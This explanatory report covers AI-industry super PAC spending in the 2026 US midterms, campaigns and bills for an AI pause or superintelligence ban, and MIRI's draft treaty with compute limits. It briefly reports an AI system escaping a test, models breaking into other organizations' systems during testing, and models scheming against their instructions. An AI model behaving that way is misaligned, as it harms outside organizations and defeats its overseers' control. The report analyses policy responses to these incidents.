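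*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not be used on elections. The published figures are compatible with that, since by the end of September Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, less than the roughly $40 million it had raised from other donors. But outsiders can't check which dollars went where, because the non-profit doesn't have to name those donors. The condition also has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the staff and the issue campaigns, other donors' money becomes available for elections.

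Guardrails Alliance, which Shaunna Thomas founded, launched in June 2026 to oppose industry groups such as Leading the Future. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, it spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a House Democrat from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost.

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, were hiding this information. Think Big had reported sending 96.8% of its payments to one new company, and American Mission 94.4% to another. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* states that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the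 spending began. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) found that both companies listed mail centers as their offices. If the complaint is right, the public can see which candidates the money was for, but not who made the advertisements or what they cost.

### Why the totals differ

News reports gave very different totals for the same networks, largely because they counted different things.

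| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money announced or raised | $140 million | $80 million, by its non-profit parent |
| All midterm spending, as reported by Bloomberg | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in races for Congress | About $37 million | About $26 million |

An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a named candidate without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs must report each one to the FEC, so the bottom row is the best basis for comparison. The figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed. The figure for Public First is the sum of $18.5 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and $7.9 million for its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

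The totals in the middle row are larger, probably because they include state races, overheads and gifts to other committees. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The $63 million for Public First is the group's own figure. Some of the $140 million never arrived, including a second $25 million the Brockmans had planned to give. Adding up what each committee raised would also count some money twice. Think Big received $25 million, and all but about $500,000 of it came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

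All AI super PACs together have spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, as quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This total is about $15 million more than the two networks' independent expenditures and probably includes committees outside them, such as Guardrails Alliance.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

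Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a crowded Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Weigel wrote at the time that Bores wasn't close to being the front-runner, and that becoming the industry's first enemy had helped his campaign.

The network released its first two advertisements that December. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and referred only to "promoting American technology investment". The other, against Bores, did discuss AI, saying his bill would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate the technology and "crush innovation". It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's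 $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this claim false. Bores had donors from effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety, and Bankman-Fried had once funded groups in that movement.

Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, according to every source. Its filings with the FEC (2026) show a running total of $6.46 million on 10 June, which reached $8.16 million by the end.

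Estimates of the spending for Bores range from $13 million to $19 million. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main opposing networks. Subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million from Public First. Bloomberg put Public First's spending at $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest figure, $19 million, which covers all the super PACs favoring AI safety. Two smaller ones, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, spent about $2.5 million combined before the primary, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

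Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who got 39% of the vote. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but there are other good explanations. Lasher had been the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to support him. Together with Think Big's $8 million, that brought the money against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, close to the $19 million for Bores.

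By February, only 12% of Bores's contributions had come from inside the district, and he had raised more in Berkeley, California, than in Manhattan, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* (2026). Donations don't directly measure support among voters, but a candidate supported largely by people outside the district who are worried about AI may struggle against a well-connected local rival.

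The primary also offered voters little choice on AI. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. He told the crowd that he wouldn't take cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's.

The attack on Bores may have lost him votes in the final weeks, but it also brought him attention and provoked Public First into supporting him with millions of dollars. He finished second in a race he hadn't been close to leading. Without the attack, he might have won or finished further behind.

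### Whether other legislators took fright

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that taking the lead on AI regulation without the industry's input would make them targets, while Public First wanted to show that they could count on its support. Leading the Future's spending could therefore have deterred other politicians even if the advertisements changed few votes in Manhattan.

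Deterrence is hard to observe, because legislators who drop a bill rarely explain why. The visible evidence suggests that it was weak. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary in Utah after defying the White House over an AI bill. Axios concluded the next day, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". A month later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with sponsors from both parties.

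George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed another bill, which would monitor AI systems that can do AI research. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, cited an AI system's escape from a test the month before. Alarm over the summer's incidents could have produced these bills even if campaign spending had some deterrent effect. A fairer test would be whether legislators who expected a hard primary stopped sponsoring AI bills more often than similar legislators who didn't expect one.

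Two of Leading the Future's donors pulled back. OpenAI employees objected strongly after the Bores race, and Brockman backed out of the second $25 million. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

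### What 41 wins out of 48 means

According to a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit after the November election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, as had ten of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi, so its final win rate will be between 85% and 90%.

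Most of Leading the Future's candidates were never in much danger of losing. Of the four in close general-election races that had been decided by then, Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina lost, and Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won.

| Leading the Future's candidates | Backed | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Moskowitz | 4 | 1 | 25% |
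| Everyone else | 44 | 40–42 | 91–95% |
| Total | 48 | 41–43 | 85–90% |

This split is rough, since reporters wrote about these four partly because most of them lost, and "everyone else" includes at least one close race, Hyde-Smith's. Sledge used independent race ratings instead and found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

Safe seats alone could produce a record like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance:

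Expected wins = (40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.40) = 42

It would expect 42 of 48 candidates to win even if it never bought an advertisement. Public First's record shows how much the choice of races matters. During the primary season, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu reported that Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, losing only Bores's. Its win rate fell once the general election was included. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans, who did very badly that year regardless of their views on AI.

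Giving to candidates who are already likely to win can still make sense. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that donors may want a few friends in Congress who can stop a bill. If so, how those members later act is a better measure of success than election results.

Candidates supported by Leading the Future have so far taken mixed positions on AI. The network paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who ended up favoring state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who benefited from nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's position.

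### Separating AI from the Democratic wave

Graham's defeat was Leading the Future's most expensive loss. Trump had picked her for the race and had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future supported her in the final weeks. Citation Needed puts their spending at $5.2 million, while early news reports put it between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Carson said afterwards that the result showed "being pro-data center can't help you".

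The national swing explains most of the result. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by about 1.5 points, and Democrats won the 2026 House vote by 14, a swing of 15.5 points. If South Carolina had swung by the same amount, Graham would have won by about 2.5 points, with a little over 51% of the vote. She got 46.5%, roughly five points less. Data centers might account for some of that gap, but so might the two candidates' strengths and weaknesses, and no state moves exactly with the country.

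Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who helped write Colorado's AI law, made AI regulation central to his campaign for the state's 8th district. Public First backed him, and he won. But a Republican had taken the seat by less than one point in 2024, so almost any Democrat would have won it in 2026.

Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco needs a different explanation, because the city elects Democrats in any year. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He had also represented the city in the state Senate since 2016, and voters there knew him for much more than AI.

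Contests within a party are more informative because a national swing can't decide them, and their results were mixed. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores but also spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary in Illinois. Gomez, an incumbent Democrat, lost in a Democratic year, though Guardrails Alliance was only one of the forces against him.

Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary in North Carolina is perhaps the race most likely to have been decided by AI money. She narrowly won it in March against a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Public First's Democratic arm reported about $1.6 million in spending for her between 19 and 23 February, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Spending that much so late in a close primary had a reasonable chance of changing the result.

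### What advertising can change

Research on persuasion supports the networks' preference for primaries. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

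They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who might care. Campaigns could also persuade people long before an election, but the effect faded by election day. Campaign contact did work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so the result is weaker evidence about television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied broadcast advertising in American elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets. In a 2022 article in the *American Political Science Review*, they reported that candidates gained votes when they advertised more than their opponents. The effect was much larger in less prominent contests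 than in presidential races.

The effects of even successful advertisements fade quickly. During the 2006 Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where and when about $2 million of a candidate's advertising ran. Support for the candidate rose sharply, but most of the gain had disappeared about a week later.

Advertising can matter in House and Senate races if one side runs many more advertisements than the other, close to the vote, about a candidate people don't know well. The Bores race met only some of these conditions. Most voters probably knew little about him at first, but his supporters outspent Think Big, and Think Big had spent about $2.4 million, nearly a third of its total, before April. Those early advertisements had probably lost most of their effect by June.

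Spending more in the general election might not have saved many of Leading the Future's candidates. The network spent most of its money in the primaries because, according to UA.News, citing TechCrunch, it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. That reasoning fits the research. It is also a less embarrassing explanation for the network's retreat than the one from Sledge's sources, who said it had realized how unpopular AI had become.

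### What Congress has done since

The new members can't vote until January 2027, so people already in office acted first. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides leads it with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had proposed a mandatory off switch. According to Lau and colleagues, it has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI bills. They also intend to use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why an AI system has malfunctioned or been compromised, and to advise Congress.

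A caucus is an informal group that can recruit supporters for a bill and work out a compromise, but it can't summon witnesses or send a bill to the House floor. This caucus doesn't seem to be a result of election spending, since Whitesides and Moran had both proposed AI bills before November.

Foushee may have more direct influence because she co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. After the election, she promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency standards. If AI money did save her in the primary, it kept a supporter of regulation in that role, though Allam might have supported regulation too.

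Much depends on which committees handle AI. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI, but Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, hadn't ruled it out as of October. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the 1 December election for Democratic leader to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

A special panel could bring together hearings that would otherwise be scattered across several committees, and a single staff could build expertise. But such panels can usually only investigate, not send bills to the floor, so AI bills would still have to go through the existing committees.

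Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank and intends to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the industry backs.

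## Campaigning for a pause or a ban

People who want to halt AI development need Congress to pass a bill, while a super PAC's donors may be satisfied with a few allies in Congress who can stop one. Campaigners for a halt have had to start by persuading politicians that the idea is worth discussing. They have tried open letters and protests, and since September 2026 they have also had a federal bill to support.

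### Open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

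No halt followed. Seven weeks later Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next major model, and in July Musk launched his own AI company. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, but he criticized the letter at the same time, so there is little reason to call this a concession.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said six months afterwards that the letter had achieved more than he expected, pointing to hearings in the US Senate and Britain's planned summit on AI safety. The best evidence for his view is from April 2023, when 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act called for a global AI summit. They wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist claims but agreed with its core message, that AI needed political attention, which is nearly conclusive evidence that the letter influenced those 12 members.

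The letter's link to the summit Britain held that November is weaker. Rishi Sunak had just met the heads of three AI companies, who were issuing their own warnings, and ChatGPT had already made AI a leading news story. The letter probably made a summit easier to propose, but the governments that attended didn't agree to any pause.

In October 2025 FLI published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Those conditions make the prohibition closer to a long pause than a ban. The statement did not call for restrictions on existing products, which probably helped it attract signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

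Five months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls this "a reasonable pause". The bill's text on GovInfo opens with findings, which explain the bill but impose no duties. They cite both FLI texts and quote Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". The citations show that the drafters used the letters, but Sanders might have written the same bill without them.

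In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology, and they risk more by signing than public figures outside the industry do. Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace that September. But by then, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, so the letter's influence is hard to separate from the effect of those incidents.

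Some employees went further and endorsed Sanders's next bill by name. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds legal demonstrations and lobbies for an international pause. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

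One of PauseAI's clearer results came from a narrow demand. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about its new models. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made a similar accusation in an open letter that PauseAI had organized, without asking Google to stop developing AI.

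In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies also stopped. All three strikes ended within about a month without either company agreeing. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined. That was close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted, but he said it months later and in answer to a direct question, so it is only weak evidence that their strike influenced him.

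### Whether protest changes votes

Large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. If those places later vote the protesters' way, the protests may not have affected the vote.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three co-authors used the weather to get around this problem. They studied rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people at home in some places, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Madestam and his co-authors compared rainy and dry places that had been about equally likely to get rain that day.

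Where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies, more people attended, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. By the study's estimates, each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively. This is good evidence that protest can change votes, as long as rain that day affected later politics only by shrinking the rallies.

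AI protests have been far smaller than the Tea Party's, which drew hundreds of thousands of people to more than 500 places. The Tea Party also shared many of the Republican Party's existing goals. Even if each of the 60 people who protested outside Google DeepMind had produced ten votes, those 600 votes would probably have been spread across many constituencies. The local campaigns against data centers look more like the Tea Party because residents are organizing in many towns, but most of those residents want something other than a pause.

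### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before publishing its text. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sanders' office, they justified the bill mainly by citing the summer's AI incidents. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they couldn't operate their models safely, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

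The Standard gives the most complete account of the bill as introduced. The table also includes details from Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

| Part of the bill | Contents |
|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | S. 5493 (Sanders, 23 September); H.R. 10538 (Casar, 24 September) |
| AI that the pause covers | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations; a new AI secretary would adjust the figure every year |
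| During the pause | No training, modifying or fine-tuning of covered systems; no deployment of unreleased ones |
| End of the pause | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set the required safety rules |
| After the pause | Developers submit plans before starting work and need approval before public release |
| Permanent ban | AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
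| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly break certain provisions; a 10-year ban from the industry for some others; forced dissolution for companies |
| Committees | Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation; House Oversight and Government Reform |

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was another original House sponsor. The pause would start as soon as the bill became law, and companies that build or sell advanced AI would afterwards need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

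The compute threshold is low, at a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold in 2023, and by mid-2025 the group had counted more than 30 models that did. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, since work on smaller models could continue and released models could stay on sale. But read literally, the ban on fine-tuning would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

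The pause has no end date, and its length would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the new secretary. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it with weak rules, depending on their view of AI companies. The Department of Education opened less than seven months after Congress created it in 1979, but it took over existing programs and staff. A new department that also had to write technical rules from scratch would probably need more than a year.

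Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The definition in an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that some chatbots already qualified. The version in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers AI that exceeds people "across most domains". Someone would still have to decide which domains count and how to measure human ability in each.

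The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. A laboratory can test for these abilities more easily than for superintelligence, but some existing models may have them. Apollo Research has observed models scheming against their instructions in experiments, so the bill could outlaw products people use now if "deceive humans" is read strictly.

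Neither version has become law, and both will expire when the current Congress ends. The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Ansari has since asked her party to take up a pause and a ban on "day 1".

On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Unlike a president's declaration, a senator's has no legal force. The speech followed Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, and that announcement made it harder to call Sanders's fears eccentric.

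Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders cited votes in 46 of 47 communities to stop or limit data centers, a slightly higher count than in the published trackers. Those votes were not about a pause. The September polls that did cover one, with support at 48% and 68%, are more relevant to his bill.

### How much to ask for

The people most worried about AI have never agreed on how much to ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued in *Time* that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organization, wanted to take the case for a pause directly to the public. Supporters of this approach think that a simple demand is easier to rally people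 around, and that legislators who hear only proposals for incident reporting will conclude that experts want nothing more.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in the same month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills.

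Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed something between these positions in 2025. Under their bill, S. 2938, the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The department would recommend a permanent framework to Congress within 360 days, and could propose nationalizing superintelligence development, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Sanders would stop the work first, whereas the two senators would gather evidence before turning to the strictest measures.

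Some advocates of modest rules might still welcome the ban bill, because an annual audit looks mild next to a 20-year prison sentence. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme wing changes support for its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied the second group's demands and tactics.

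Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because this made the moderates seem less radical. Radical demands did not have this effect. This gives little support to the idea that asking for a ban makes audits more popular. Sanders has made a radical demand by introducing a bill, which is a conventional tactic for a senator.

A study outside the laboratory found a similar pattern for tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Other events that month could explain part of this shift.

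Neither study was about AI, and neither measured what legislators do. A large demand could help in negotiations even if it never changes public opinion. Scott Wiener's strict SB 1047 came a year before his weaker SB 53, and companies may have put up less resistance to SB 53 because they feared another bill like SB 1047. But this only works if the stricter bill has a realistic chance of becoming law. SB 1047 passed both chambers, while the ban bill faces an almost certain veto.

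Demanding a lot can also reduce support, as it seems to have done in Britain, where fewer MPs and peers backed a ban than had signed ControlAI's milder statement.

The choice matters less for a group with enough staff to do both. PauseAI could campaign for a halt and also urge a senator to vote for audits. The two goals conflict when a committee has time for only one AI bill, or when a modest law would let legislators tell worried voters that they had dealt with the problem.

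### What stands in the way

President Trump opposes a ban on superintelligence. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly the day before Sanders introduced his bill. He also announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If people adopt his term for all AI, a superintelligence ban will sound like a plan to outlaw chatbots, and campaigners will have to explain the difference each time. The two Senate bills add to the confusion because they define superintelligence differently, and the compute threshold in S. 2938 is ten times higher than in the other bill.

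The proposed department also conflicts with the administration's policy abroad. On 1–2 September the G20 countries endorsed principles on technology policy at a meeting that two senior US officials co-hosted. The principles advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast.

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January. To reach the 67 votes needed to override a veto, Sanders would need 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supported him, which he can't count on. His most promising route to Republican voters may be Steve Bannon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the two as united against data centers, and in September both attended a conference in Washington on AI legislation. Bannon was also part of the coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but that coalition only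 had to block a measure, not pass one.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would start the pause anyway and direct the AI and State departments to seek an agreement. Sanders answers the objection about China by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports a joint ban better than it supports his domestic pause, because the two leaders agreed in 1987 to destroy missiles on both sides, and the United States didn't destroy its missiles first. Ro Khanna called for starting with a smaller agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Winning votes for a larger agreement wouldn't settle whether anyone could check that China was keeping it.

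The industry can also point to benefits that would be lost in a halt. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund, called a ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that it would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and deprive families of lower costs. Developers have their own reason to resist. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that their valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs.

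Money from the safety side may not go to a ban campaign either, since half of what Public First's non-profit parent raised came from Anthropic, which the bill would regulate. The bill does have support from outside the AI safety movement. In its petition *Congress*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch asks members of Congress to sponsor it.

Threats of violence could damage the campaign more than its opponents' advertising. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning of a threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. The group disavowed him and restated its commitment to nonviolence. Opponents have little reason to distinguish the group from him, and voters may not know that Stop AI and PauseAI are separate organizations.

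In the radical flank experiments, moderates benefited from another group's extreme tactics, but participants had just read a description that kept the two groups apart. In real elections during the 1960s civil rights era, nonviolent protests moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats and violent protests moved them toward the Republicans, according to a 2020 study by Omar Wasow. He estimates that the shift toward the Republicans probably decided the 1968 presidential election.

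## What a pause would need, and whether it would work

If one or more governments agreed to halt advanced AI work, they would have to decide which activities to stop, at what scale and for whom, how to check compliance, and when to end the halt. A bad choice on any of these could let AI development go on much as before.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each. They admit that governments lack the political will to sign it and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, but they think the alternative is worse.

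### What would stop

A pause on training would stop developers from building new models but let people keep using existing ones. A pause on deployment alone would let companies keep building more powerful models without releasing them. It would protect the public from new products, but not from a model that breaks into outside systems during testing, as several did in summer 2026.

Stopping large training runs would also leave a gap, because AI improves partly through algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, although they say this is normally a bad idea. Their draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training one model across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Factories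 could still make AI chips, but inspectors would track the chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly production.

The draft sorts training runs by the computation they use:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
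| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Retraining an existing model with more than 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit in the Sanders–Casar bill is ten times MIRI's. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so no treaty could take them out of use, but the limit on retraining would at least make them harder to improve.

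### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

A limit counted in operations works only while a given amount of computation produces roughly the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today, the threshold in California's SB 53. The time until an equally capable model needs only 10^25 is:

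Years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Until 10^25 is enough | Until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The two faster rates illustrate how much the answer depends on the pace of research. Even at the slowest rate, after about two years a law that capped training at 10^25 would permit a model as capable as one that takes ten times that limit to train today.

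This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the cap, but they may not. Progress could slow, because researchers often need a large training run to find out whether an idea works at scale, and companies would probably spend less on ideas they couldn't use. If improvement slowed to 1.5 times a year, the first step would take 5.7 years. Progress could also speed up, because a cap on training doesn't stop anyone from using existing models to search for better algorithms. It can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

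A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, and Sanders and Casar would have a new secretary adjust theirs every year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the secretary would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year just to hold AI's abilities steady. A cap of 10^25 would fall to 10^23 in a little over four years. Each cut would catch more universities and small companies with no interest in superintelligence, and the prohibited work would become easier to hide. MIRI wants to restrict research too, mainly because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous if algorithms kept improving.

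### One country or many

A pause in the United States alone would be the easiest kind to enforce, because inspectors could enter data centers under American law and nobody would have to protect one government's secrets from another. But it might not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere.

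These are rough estimates from 2025. Chinese companies might take longer than six months to catch up if they currently learn a lot from American advances, or less if American researchers moved abroad. Once they caught up, a longer American pause would no longer hold back the world's most advanced AI and would mainly affect which country built it.

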